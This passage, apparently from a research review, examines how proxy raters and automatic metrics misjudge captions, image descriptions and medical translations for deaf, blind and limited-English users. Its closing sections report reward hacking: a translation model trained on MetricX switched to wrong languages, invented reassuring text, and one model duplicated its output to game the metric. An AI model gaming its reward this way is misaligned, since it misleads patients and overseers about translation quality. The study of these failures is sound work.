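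A company that used hearing people as proxy raters would therefore judge overall quality reasonably well, but might put too much weight on delay for viewers who don't use the sound. Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024), in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, found a similar difference over errors. They showed clips to 54 DHH and 17 hearing people, and the hearing group complained more strongly that the TV captions had too many mistakes. Hearing viewers can compare the text with the sound, and the DHH viewers may also have been more used to bad captions, since several participants said they expected little from live television.

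Ratings also varied widely between individuals. In the Gallaudet study, the standard deviation of the ratings for a single video was often above 1.5 to 2 points, so an average of 5 could easily include ratings of 3 and 7. The correlations compare each metric with an average of about 17 ratings, so they overstate how well that metric would predict any one viewer's opinion.

This is one reason Thompson and colleagues are wary of turning metrics into official targets. Drawing on a book by C. Thi Nguyen, they warn of *value capture*, where a score meant to represent people's needs becomes the goal. Captioners would then aim for a high score and overlook needs that differ from the average. They suggest using metrics to track how completely captions record the words and sounds, and letting viewers' own devices adapt the captions.

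Their warning concerns regulation, but it applies at least as strongly to training. ASR developers already use negative WER as a reward, and training will push WER down harder than any broadcaster would. In the Gallaudet study, viewers rated the captions with half the WER no better. WER still has some use as a reward, since a system that gets most words wrong is no good to anyone. But once captions are fairly accurate, further reductions in WER may have little to do with what viewers notice or need.

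### Why an earlier metric looked better

Kafle and Huenerfauth's 2017 results were much more encouraging. They showed 30 DHH people 45 pairs of captions from a simulated business meeting. Both captions in a pair had the same WER, but one had a much better ACE score. Participants rated each caption on a ten-level scale from "Useless" to "Useful". They preferred the captions with the better ACE scores, and their ratings correlated at 0.74 with ACE but only 0.11 with WER.

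The comparison put WER at a disadvantage because the researchers had picked pairs of captions that differed in ACE but had kept WER between about 25% and 30% for every caption. With so little variation, WER could predict almost nothing. This was a fair way to show that the same number of errors can do different amounts of harm, but it didn't show that ACE would be the better metric for ordinary captions. In later studies, both metrics varied. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation with viewers' quality ratings.

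| Study | Captions | WER | ACE or ACE2 | NER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kafle and Huenerfauth | ASR errors, chosen to differ in ACE | 0.11 | 0.74 (ACE) | – |
| Arroyo Chavez and colleagues | Live TV, appearing in blocks | 0.36 | 0.63 (ACE2) | – |
| Arroyo Chavez and colleagues | Live TV, scrolling | 0.44 | 0.53 (ACE2) | – |
| Thompson and colleagues | Live TV, synchronised | 0.69 | 0.63 (ACE2) | 0.65 |
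| Thompson and colleagues | ASR, synchronised | 0.39 | 0.29 (ACE2) | 0.38 |

ACE2 still had an advantage in 2024, but not in a 2026 study with three times as many participants and nearly twice as many clips. The 2024 averages were noisy because each came from only about eight ratings. One news clip with a WER of 51.9% averaged 5.38 out of 7 in one caption style, while another with a WER of 22.2% averaged 2.43.

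Another difference is that in 2017 participants had the correct text at the top of the screen while they rated the captions. They could tell that "relief worker" should have been "lead recruiter" and mark the caption down. In the later studies, deaf viewers had only the caption and the picture, as they would at home. A metric that gives extra weight to changes of meaning will agree best with raters who can see that the meaning has changed, so showing viewers the correct text may partly explain ACE's success. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, although a study could easily show the same captions to two groups of deaf viewers and give only one group the transcript.

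### What viewers' ratings can't show

Suppose the caption reads "do take this medicine with milk or fruit juice". A deaf viewer could reasonably give it 7 for quality and 7 for understanding, because it is clear, grammatical and on time, and she has understood every word. The researcher can learn from her ratings that the text made sense to her, but not whether it matched what the speaker said.

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that self-assessed understanding differs from comprehension tested with a quiz, but argue that the viewer's own experience should come first. This seems right for delay, layout and reading effort, but not for a caption that drops the word "not", because that error doesn't affect the viewer's experience. A single question after the clip, such as whether one may take the medicine with milk, would reveal the problem. In the Gallaudet study, ratings of understanding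 and quality had a correlation of 0.72, so the question about understanding partly repeated the one about quality and can't replace a test.

Viewers also report errors that aren't there. In a pilot study, Arroyo Chavez and colleagues showed 22 DHH people silent clips, some with professional captions that were about 99% accurate and others with live TV captions. For two of the four professionally captioned clips, half of the participants reported errors. In the main study, some participants complained of delays although the researchers had synchronised the captions. Viewers still rated the professional captions higher than the live ones on average (5.28 against 3.09 in the pilot). But a reward model trained on their reports of individual errors would learn from missed errors and many false alarms.

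### Invented text

ASR systems sometimes write words that nobody said. These *hallucinations* are a particular danger for deaf viewers because the invented text can read fluently. *HALAS*, a dataset from Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), is the most careful recent collection of them. The researchers ran seven recognisers, including four versions of OpenAI's Whisper, on recordings of company earnings calls and selected the clips on which the systems disagreed most. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 of these clips and marked any text that didn't correspond in sound to the speech. Two people checked each clip, and a third made the final decision.

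Each of the seven systems invented text in between 21% and 44% of the clips. These figures don't measure everyday rates, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult audio. A small set of phrases such as "thank you" and "okay" accounted for more than half of the inventions, and many were harmless. But Barański and colleagues also had a language model grade the inventions, with "severe" meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker had said. It classed more than a quarter as severe even for the three systems with the mildest errors, and more than 38% for three others.

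Word error rate (WER) was a poor guide to which captions contained invented text. Some captions with invented text had a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen, which most people would consider good. A measure of how natural the text sounded was even less useful, because invented text was often as fluent as the rest. The best detector the researchers tried on one Whisper model used signals from inside the recogniser. It caught 59% of the captions with invented text, and 54% of the captions it flagged contained some. Two older language models did worse, even though they could compare the captions with the correct transcript.

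Koenecke and colleagues' 2024 study of Whisper estimated how often this happens in less carefully selected recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the study found unsupported content in about 1% of transcriptions, and that roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. That is about four such cases in every thousand transcriptions, too few to have much effect on an average WER or on a survey in which each person watches 16 clips. Unsupported content was more common in recordings with long pauses. The 2026 paper also cites a 2025 test in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40% of recordings that contained no speech. WER is undefined for such recordings because N is zero.

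*Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that newer recognisers that attach a language model to a speech encoder still produce content that departs from the speech. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) interfered with the stage at which two recognisers tie their text to the audio, to study how this becomes possible. The systems then produced garbled or repetitive text, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent invention. Losing the link to the audio may therefore be necessary for a hallucination, but it isn't enough to explain why the invented text reads so well.

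A deaf viewer can see that a garbled caption is wrong and look for the information elsewhere, but nothing alerts her to a fluent, invented sentence that fits the programme. If developers trained a recogniser only on deaf viewers' ratings, it could earn a higher reward by replacing garbled text with a plausible guess. They could catch the guess by comparing the caption with a reference transcript, but the transcript may also be wrong. The annotators for *HALAS* often found mistakes in the transcripts that came with the recordings, and an arbitrator had to correct them.

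## How sighted raters and blind users judge image descriptions

Developers can check a caption against a transcript of what the speaker said, but a picture has no single correct description. Two people can describe the same photo accurately with few words in common, if one describes a coat for sale and the other describes the woman wearing it. Someone has to decide which description is better, and in most research that person can see the picture.

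### What blind people want to know

For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind or low-vision people in the United States about pictures in seven settings. One participant complained that a social network sometimes described a photo only as "person, shoes, and trees", which left her wondering whether the person was wearing anything else. The table shows what participants mainly wanted in five of the settings.

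| Where the picture appears | What participants wanted to know |
|---|---|
| News | Who is there, what is happening, how people look and feel, what a protest sign says |
| Social media | Which friends are in the picture, their expressions, what they are doing |
| Shopping | Colour first, then cut, material, pockets and fit; for used goods, scratches and dents |
| Job sites | Whether staff look happy, how they dress, what the office is like |
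| Dating | Hair, build, expression, clothes, tattoos, and where the person took the photo |

A photo of a woman in a red coat would need a different description in each row. Participants also wanted to know why a picture was included. One pointed out that a news site may have 1,500 pictures of a protest and publish two, and wanted to know why those two were chosen. The answer may be in the surrounding article, but it isn't in the photo.

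The participants' answers about dating sites are guesses, because none of them had ever visited one. None could remember finding a described picture on a job site either. The interviews are better evidence about shopping and social media, which many participants used.

Some developers already give models the text around a picture. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) describes earlier systems that could, for example, replace "woman" with "Mira". But it reports that earlier researchers had not asked blind and low-vision readers what they thought of such automatic descriptions.

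### The same picture in different articles

In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) measured how much the surrounding text matters. They paired each of 18 pictures with the opening paragraphs of three Wikipedia articles. For example, a photo of a church appeared with the articles on roofs, building materials and the Christian cross. Crowd workers then described the pictures for people who couldn't see them, with no instructions about what to include. Their descriptions averaged 25 words.

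Sixteen BLV people and 59 sighted people rated the descriptions, and the comparison between the groups uses the 68 descriptions that both groups rated. Each participant read the article and the description, then answered five questions on five-point scales. The questions asked how good the description was overall, how well it helped them imagine the picture, whether it gave the relevant information, how much irrelevant information it added, and how well the picture fit the article. Sighted participants first answered without seeing the picture, then saw it and could change every answer except the one about imagining it.

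Kreiss and colleagues found that sighted and blind or low-vision (BLV) people's ratings correlated on every question, at about 0.5 for overall quality, imaginability and irrelevant information, and above 0.6 for relevance. Sighted people agreed with BLV people about as closely whether or not they saw the picture, except on how well the picture fitted the article, where the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.67 when they saw it.

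The Wikipedia study is good evidence that sighted and blind people judge accurate descriptions similarly, which supports using sighted proxy raters. But it can't show whether they would agree about a fluent description of something that isn't in the picture. People who could see the pictures wrote the descriptions, so there were probably few errors for the pictures to reveal. Sighted participants also had their first answers in front of them when they rated again, which encouraged them to leave those answers unchanged. The result seems to conflict with Huh and colleagues, who found that sighted people without the photo were a poor substitute for blind raters, but they were mostly testing answers by AI models, some of which contained false information.

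Relevance mattered to BLV raters about as much as being able to imagine the picture. In a regression that predicted their overall ratings from their other answers, relevance had a weight of 0.44 and imaginability 0.42. This suggests that context affected their ratings, since otherwise imaginability should have been enough to predict them. Sighted ratings followed the same pattern.

BLV participants gave longer descriptions higher overall ratings, but sighted participants did not. Both groups rated longer descriptions worse for including irrelevant information, though the correlation with length was stronger among sighted participants (−0.47, against −0.28 among BLV participants). BLV participants apparently accepted some irrelevant information in order to get more detail about the image. Many guidelines for alt text, which sighted people often write, recommend keeping it short.

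The Wikipedia readers' preference for longer descriptions is compatible with the impatience that Huh and colleagues found among BLV raters. The longest Wikipedia description had 541 characters, roughly a paragraph, and no reader had asked a specific question. Expanding "a church" to two full sentences helps someone who has nothing else to go on, but expanding two sentences to a page doesn't help someone who wanted to know the colour of a shirt. A reward model fitted to the Wikipedia ratings would score longer descriptions higher, and training could then push the system to lengths that no participant rated.

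### What researchers ask of sighted raters

Kreiss told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the views of blind and low-vision (BLV) people are essential, but that developers often need "much more data than we can get from the low-incidence BLV population". Recruiting BLV participants is slow, and many crowd-work platforms don't work with screen readers. Sighted people therefore do much of the rating, and their instructions matter a good deal.

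*Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), a study of spoken descriptions for videos, has sighted raters judge whether the descriptions cover the visual information a blind user needs to understand the video. A rater who has never followed a video by ear has to guess what that information is. *PoSh* (2025), which proposes a new metric for detailed descriptions, avoids this guesswork by showing annotators the image and a description labelled "correct". The annotators grade generated descriptions on mistakes, missing details and how well they could replace the correct one. This makes the task clearer, but a detail counts as missing only if the correct description includes it.

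A third approach is to give the rater a real user's question. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), researchers compared pairs of descriptions for 92 photos. They knew what a blind or low-vision user had asked about the photo, but the models were not given the question. The researchers judged mainly whether each description answered it. This approach seems the best of the three because the rater can see the photo and knows what the user wanted. It only works when someone has recorded that, and people browsing a news site rarely say what they want to know about an image.

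### Scores that leave out the article

Even sighted ratings cost money, so developers also use metrics that need no human judgment or reference description. A well-known one, *CLIPScore*, uses a model called CLIP to turn the picture and the text into two vectors (long lists of numbers) and measures how nearly they point in the same direction. In the Wikipedia study, it distinguished matching descriptions from mismatched ones, averaging 0.73 for the right pairs and 0.43 after Kreiss and colleagues shuffled them. But among descriptions of the right picture, its scores did not correlate significantly with anyone's ratings.

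One of the paper's examples shows why a score computed from only the picture and the description can't succeed. A photo shows a park with a gazebo in the middle and a sculpture in front. Suppose description G covers the gazebo and description S covers the sculpture. Readers of an article on gazebos give G 5 and S 2, while readers of an article on sculpture give G 2 and S 5. (These ratings are invented.) The score must rate each description the same in both articles, so whichever description it ranks higher, the ranking is wrong for one article. If both articles are equally common, the best it can do is give each description 3.5. More training data wouldn't help, because the score is computed without the article.

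A reward model that receives only the photo and the description has the same limitation. If it is trained on ratings from many settings, it will learn an average of what shoppers, news readers and friends want.

Kreiss and colleagues tried adding the article to CLIPScore. Multiplied out, their formula is

score = |d| × cos(d, i) + (|c| − |d|) × cos(d, c)

where d, i and c are the vectors for the description, the image and the article, |d| and |c| are the lengths of two of them, and cos measures how closely two vectors agree. The first term rewards a match with the picture and the second a match with the article. The article's weight depends on a difference in vector length, which is an odd way to set it. If |c| and |d| are equal, the article drops out.

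The change raised the correlation with overall ratings from 0.08 to 0.20 for BLV participants and from 0.14 to 0.33 for sighted participants who had seen the picture. With 68 descriptions, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so the 0.20 for BLV participants could still be due to chance. The paper presents the formula only as a proof of concept.

Another metric, *SPURTS*, scores the style of the text without using the picture. Its scores correlated with BLV ratings but not with sighted ones. They also rise with length. Length alone accounted for 15.2% of the variation in BLV ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this only to 16.6%. Using SPURTS as a reward would mostly encourage longer text, whether or not the text described the right picture.

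### Do standard metrics favour sighted raters?

Most research on image description uses metrics that compare the output with reference descriptions. BLEU counts the words and short phrases that a description shares with the references, and penalizes descriptions that are shorter than the references. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms, and considers their order. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.

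Suppose the reference is "can of Coke Zero on a kitchen counter". The caption "can of Diet Coke on a kitchen counter" names the wrong drink, but seven of its eight words are in the reference, so the simplest version of BLEU gives it 0.88. The caption "Coke Zero" is correct and may be all a blind person wanted. Both its words match, but BLEU's penalty for short captions cuts its score to exp(1 − 8/2), or 0.05.

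Kapur and Kreiss (2024), in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences*, tested these metrics on the ratings from the Wikipedia study. They scored each of the 68 descriptions against the others people had written for the same picture and article. Every metric correlated more strongly with sighted ratings than with BLV ratings, and the correlations with sighted ratings were more often significant. None of the metrics correlated with length, which BLV participants cared about, and Kapur and Kreiss suggest this is one cause of the gap.

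There is a duller explanation. Each description had only four BLV ratings, and an average of four opinions is noisy. Noise lowers any correlation:

observed r = true r × √reliability

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in average ratings that comes from real differences between descriptions rather than from who happened to rate them. It rises with the number of ratings per description. The sighted group probably had more ratings per description, since 59 people rating 17 descriptions each produced about 1,000 ratings. The 68 descriptions were the ones with the most ratings, so they averaged somewhere between about four ratings each (if the ratings were spread evenly over all 272 descriptions in the collection) and about 15 (if the 68 received all of them).

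The table assumes that a metric has the same true correlation, 0.40, with both groups' opinions. The first column is the expected correlation between two raters from the same group. These values are assumptions because neither paper reports them.

| Agreement between two raters | Ratings per description | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
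| 0.3 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The BLV and sighted groups could therefore value the same things and still show different correlations (0.28 or 0.32 for the BLV group, 0.35 or 0.37 for the sighted group). The last row is plausible, since *CANVAS* (Nagarajan, 2026) cites work by An and colleagues in which BLV users differed widely over whether a model's descriptions were detailed and concise enough.

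Noise can also explain why the sighted correlations were more often significant. If the true correlation is 0.28 for both groups and agreement between raters is 0.3, the expected correlation would be 0.22 with four ratings per description and 0.25 with eight. Only the second is above the significance threshold of 0.24.

The published results don't rule this out. Kapur and Kreiss don't report correcting for reliability or testing the difference between the groups. With 68 descriptions, two correlations would have to differ by roughly 0.2 for the difference to be clearly more than chance. The consistency across metrics is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the six are versions of BLEU and all six compare the same texts.

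But noise can't explain everything. It weakens correlations, so if BLV ratings were simply a noisier copy of sighted ratings, they would also correlate less with length. They correlated more, so the preference for longer descriptions looks real, at least among these 16 people. Kapur and Kreiss also found that when they added references written for other articles, the metrics' correlations with BLV ratings mostly fell while those with sighted ratings mostly rose. Noise alone wouldn't move the two groups in opposite directions, but the pattern varied between metrics and may be due to chance.

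Even if sighted and BLV raters really do differ over length, the metrics may not be much worse for BLV users. If length explains 15% of the variation in BLV ratings, a metric unrelated to length loses about 8% of its correlation, so 0.40 becomes 0.37. If length explains 30%, 0.40 becomes 0.33. These losses are about the same size as those from noise, and the two can't be separated using the published figures. The ratings are public, so one could check by drawing four sighted ratings per description at random, many times over, and seeing whether the gap remains.

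With the reliabilities in the first two rows of the table, the same correction raises the correlation between BLV and sighted overall ratings from an observed 0.5 to about 0.7, so the two groups appear more alike than they do in the raw figures. The case against BLEU doesn't depend on these correlations. BLEU can score a full sentence that names the wrong drink above a two-word caption that names the right one. That makes it a bad guide to caption quality for everyone, and blind users can't catch the error by looking at the can.

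### Photos that blind people take

The pictures in a test matter as much as the raters. Wikipedia's photos are mostly sharp and well framed. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines the photos that BLV people take of products at home. The title comes from one of the 86 BLV people surveyed for the study in 2025, who blamed the errors of current tools on how companies train the underlying models.

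More than three-quarters of the respondents used AI to identify products at least weekly. About 45% said they would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label, despite the apps' warnings. The error they reported most often was a caption that was accurate but left out the information they needed. One respondent asked about a lipstick and was told everything except the name of the colour. Another said that AI "just says that the product is 'beans'". A sighted rater checking for mistakes would find none in either caption.

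Garg and colleagues then tested four models on 1,859 photos from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures that blind people took. Of these, 729 had no flaws, and 1,130 were blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety.

| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
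| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any flaw | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1's error rate rose from about one in 66 on clean photos to one in four on flawed ones. A benchmark in which 95% of the photos are clean would put its accuracy at 97.3%, hiding the problem. Such a benchmark could also mislead a developer choosing a model. Llama and Molmo, which anyone can download and run privately, did almost equally well on clean photos, with 628 and 633 correct, but on flawed photos Llama got 498 right and Molmo only 408. Molmo did especially badly on rotated photos. A sighted person barely notices that a packet is sideways, but someone who can't see it may not know which way up it is.

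Many of the wrong answers were plausible. In a photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, the word "Sprite" was out of frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup and said the label had a picture of strawberries. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex cold medicine when half of the "M" was missing from the photo. Three of them identified it correctly in another photo that was blurred and rotated in the same way but showed the whole letter. The person taking the photo could not have known that moving the phone slightly would change the answer.

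These results exclude the worst photos, because the researchers kept only those in which sighted people could identify the product. BLV users probably face a higher failure rate with some of their own photos. However, the flawed group contains only photos in which at least four of five crowd workers noticed a flaw, and mild blur may do less harm. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may cope better, but that won't make clean photos more representative of the ones BLV users take. Garg and colleagues found 5,432 photos with a clear flaw and 2,599 without one among the VizWiz photos that contained text and that most crowd workers could describe. Apps now help users aim the camera, but two-thirds of those who answered the question still called taking a good photo the hardest part of the process.

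All the researchers are sighted, so they marked the captions as proxy raters, using criteria based on what BLV people had told them in the survey. They could not rely on the descriptions that came with VizWiz, because the crowd workers who wrote them had sometimes missed or misidentified the product. Four researchers spent more than three months on the low-quality images and marked 7,436 captions by hand. Even so, they couldn't reliably mark expiry dates or ingredients, which BLV people also want to know.

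### Other needs that tests miss

Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen told Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, that the usual tests relied on photos by sighted people that had a clear subject, and on short questions, often in English. To look for further gaps, his group and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University therefore surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, then tested twelve open models on tasks that the answers suggested. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey and tests.

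One task used 500 questions that blind people had asked about their own photos, translated into 34 languages. PaliGemma had the best score in English, at 75.6%, and the worst in the other languages, at 16.9%. Its training data included VizWiz questions, so the English score may partly reflect training on similar questions. Qwen2-VL had the best score in the other languages, at 44.9%. In one example, a model read a book's title when asked in English, but replied that it couldn't answer when asked the same question in Greek.

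The models also did worse on things that blind people own and sighted people mostly don't. In videos by blind and low-vision people, they recognised 52–70% of ordinary household objects but only 21–44% of assistive ones, such as a braille display. Of the eight models tested on computer-generated images of braille text, only Qwen2-VL could read it. Training on braille examples raised Llama 3.2's score from 8.5 to about 85 on a 100-point measure of how well its text matched the original. The ability seems to have been missing because nobody had trained or tested for it.

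The group scored captions with RefCLIPScore, a version of CLIPScore that also compares the text with reference captions. Qwen2-VL and Idefics3 scored about as well on photos with cultural content as on ordinary photos. But when the researchers read 100 captions, they found that about a third from each model were accurate but generic. A caption might mention a coin with a bird on it, for example, without saying which country the coin came from. As with the can of beans, a caption could suit the picture and score well while leaving out the fact the reader needed.

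Nagarajan tested somewhat newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 50 famous artworks. Every description mentioned colour, but only 16–18% used words such as "left" or "background" to say where things were. The instructions asked for colour but not layout, so the models were largely following them. A sighted person wrote the instructions, and the study did not ask any BLV listeners what they needed. At most 10% of the descriptions expressed any uncertainty, although the models may have had little to be uncertain about with paintings this famous.

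Karamolegkou and colleagues tested whether models admit uncertainty by asking about things that a video didn't show. In one example, a model was asked what was written on a parcel and answered "Amazon", though the video didn't show enough to tell. The best model handled 17.7% of such questions correctly. Telling the models to admit uncertainty helped only modestly, and some then refused to answer questions they could have answered. A test with only answerable questions can't detect guessing of this kind, which can change which model looks best. LLaVA-Video beat MiniCPM-V by 78.2% to 68.7% on questions about the colour, shape and number of objects. Once the researchers averaged in questions about position and questions with no answer, the two models were almost level, at 49.8% and 49.9%.

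## Judging translations for people who read one language

A sighted person can check an image description against the photo, but there may be nobody in the room who can check a translation against the original. Suppose a nurse who can't read Chinese writes instructions in English for a patient who is going home, and AI translates them into Chinese because the patient can't read English. The nurse knows what the patient has to do, and the patient knows whether the Chinese makes sense to her, but neither can tell whether the two texts agree.

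About 8% of people in the United States have limited English, according to *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) reports that most emergency patients who prefer another language still receive their instructions in English. Clinicians who translate them often use tools such as Google Translate, usually without the hospital's approval. If a nurse holds back a doubtful translation, the patient may therefore be left with instructions they can't read.

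### How bilingual raters score errors

Professional translators do most of the careful rating, often with a method called *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted it for testing translation systems in their 2021 paper *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Their raters read the original and the translation together, mark at most five errors in each *segment* (usually a sentence), and give each error a type and a severity. The main types are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and *locale*, which covers local conventions such as date formats. A minor error adds 1 point to the rater's total and a major error adds 5. A minor punctuation mistake adds only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. The segment's score is the average of the raters' totals, and lower is better.

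A patient's instruction sheet might read: "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine. Drink plenty of water. Call us if you have a fever." Version A of the translation is fluent, but its first sentence tells the patient to take ibuprofen with the medicine. That is one major error, which adds 5 penalty points. Version B gets every instruction right but has two clumsy phrases in each sentence. Those are six minor errors, which add 6 points, so version A gets the better score.

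Version A contains a *critical error*, one that could lead the recipient to a harmful decision. Many MQM schemes have a separate level for such errors, but Freitag and colleagues left it out because its definition often depends on context. This was reasonable for the news articles their raters scored, since nobody can say in general how much a reversed sentence in the news will harm readers. For medical instructions the context is known, and separating critical errors from other errors matters a great deal.

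Other schemes keep the top level, for critical errors, but give it different weights. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 10 points for a critical error. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to setting up MQM, has a default of 25. The EU's Directorate-General for Translation (2024) deducts 50 for a minor error and 1,500 for a critical one.

| Scheme | Version A (one reversed instruction) | Version B (six minor slips) | Better score | Minor slips that equal one reversed instruction |
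|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | 5 | 6 | A | 5 |
| *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* | 10 | 6 | B | 10 |
| *Preliminary Stage* | 25 | 6 | B | 25 |
| Directorate-General for Translation | 1,500 | 300 | B | 30 |

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. That is a sensible way to compare systems, but it doesn't take into account how much harm an error does. With a weight of 10, which the MQM standard recommended, version B would have won.

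As with captions, averaging over a longer text further hides the serious error. If version A's mistake is the only one on a sheet of 30 sentences, the sheet averages 5/30, or 0.17 points per sentence. The best human translation in the English–German part of the study averaged 0.75.

The same study also suggests what happens when raters can't read the original. In an earlier test of Chinese–English translations, crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference, so they didn't need to know any Chinese. They ranked one of the human translations last out of nine. Freitag's professional translators, who read both languages, ranked it second out of ten, well ahead of every machine. Training in translation seems to matter as well as being able to read the original, because another group of crowd workers, who were shown the Chinese, still ranked it only seventh.

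Machine translation has since caught up with human translation in some languages. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated ten English–Japanese translations, nine of them by 2025 systems. The raters marked minor and major errors, then scored each translation from 0 to 100. When they saw three versions side by side, the human translation averaged 81.3, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.2. But two raters who scored the same translation differed by 17 points on average, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst systems. One rater's score for one sheet of instructions is therefore much less informative than an average over many texts, which can still rank the systems reliably.

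Rating several versions together took about 54 seconds per segment instead of 78, and raters agreed more closely. They also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. They may have dropped some needless complaints or read less carefully. This hardly matters for ranking systems, but WMT (2026), the main annual translation competition, now also uses this kind of rating as the correct answers when it tests software that looks for errors.

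### Metrics that imitate the raters

Professional raters are slow and expensive, so developers train metrics to predict their scores. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains how COMET, a popular metric, works. A language model turns the original, the translation and a human reference translation into vectors, and a small network calculates a score from them. COMET's developers trained it on past human ratings, some of which were MQM scores and others a single number for each translation.

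A nurse who uses AI to translate instructions for a patient has no human translation to compare the output with. If she had one, she would give the patient that instead. In *quality estimation*, a metric scores a translation by comparing it only with the original text. This is the only kind of automatic score she could use to catch a bad translation before handing it over.

Metrics are better at comparing systems than at judging single texts. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on individual segments. Finding the actual errors and handling a wide range of languages remained difficult. A developer comparing two systems can average over thousands of segments, but the patient gets only one sheet. The checks are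 getting cheaper to run, though. The 2026 findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested quality estimation on Google Translate's Chinese versions of 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, chosen for their difficulty. Three bilingual physicians judged that nine of the translations carried at least a moderate clinical risk. The researchers ran a version of COMET that needs no reference translation and converted its scores into three labels. Of the nine risky translations, two got the best label, which meant that the translation was consistent with the original, five got the middle label, and two got the worst. The metric dates from 2021, and newer ones may do better, but its developers had fitted it to general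 quality ratings, in which a clinical risk counts like any other mistake.

### What happens when models train on the score

Many developers now use these metrics as rewards. *R1-T1* (2025), for example, describes a model whose reward rises with the COMET score of its translation. This requires a reference translation for every training text, and many languages have few good ones. Quality estimation avoids this problem because the developer needs only ordinary text in one language.

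In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that covers about a hundred languages, using MetricX, a leading translation metric, as the only reward. The share of its translations that were in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% afterwards.

The metric, MetricX, had rewarded this. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to translate an English sentence about safety in gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scores −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08. A Chinese version with an invented ending, saying that athletes can concentrate on training without worrying about safety, scores best, at −2.05. Another model, a very small one, learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can also use a reference translation, and it scored the second copy as if it were the reference.

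A patient who expects a Chinese translation and gets a Korean one will notice at once, though the nurse might not. Neither would notice if the translation had an ending that was not in the original.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two additions. A translation in the wrong language automatically gets −25. Any other translation gets

reward = MetricX score + 20 × F

where F measures how well the words of the two texts match:

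F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the translation that have a counterpart in the original, so invented text lowers it. R is the share of words in the original that have a counterpart in the translation, so omissions lower it. With this reward, only 4.44% of translations were in the wrong language, and the average translation was close in length to human translations. Human raters preferred the new model's English–Kannada translations to the original model's in 51% of cases and judged them equal in another 39%.

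Like word error rate, the repaired reward doesn't distinguish important words from unimportant ones. Suppose each of the seven words in "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine" has exactly one counterpart in the other language, and the translation leaves out "not". Then P is 1 and R is 6/7, which makes F 0.92 and lowers the model's reward by about 1.5 points. Leaving out "this" would have the same effect. A wrong dose might not lower F at all, because the method matches words with similar meanings, and "100" is similar to "200". Any further penalty would have to come from MetricX.

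Quality estimation is most useful as a reward for languages with few human translations, but those are also the languages with the fewest ratings to train it on. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports that COMET-Kiwi, another such metric, was poorly calibrated for underrepresented languages. To compensate, the paper averages COMET-Kiwi with a second score that directly compares the meaning of the source and the translation. Across 5,060 translations into languages such as Basque and Yoruba, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.53, so it would be harder for a model to exploit both at once.

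In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the competition's organisers also warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use quality estimation to choose among their own outputs. They left the official ranking to human raters.

### What bilingual raters may miss

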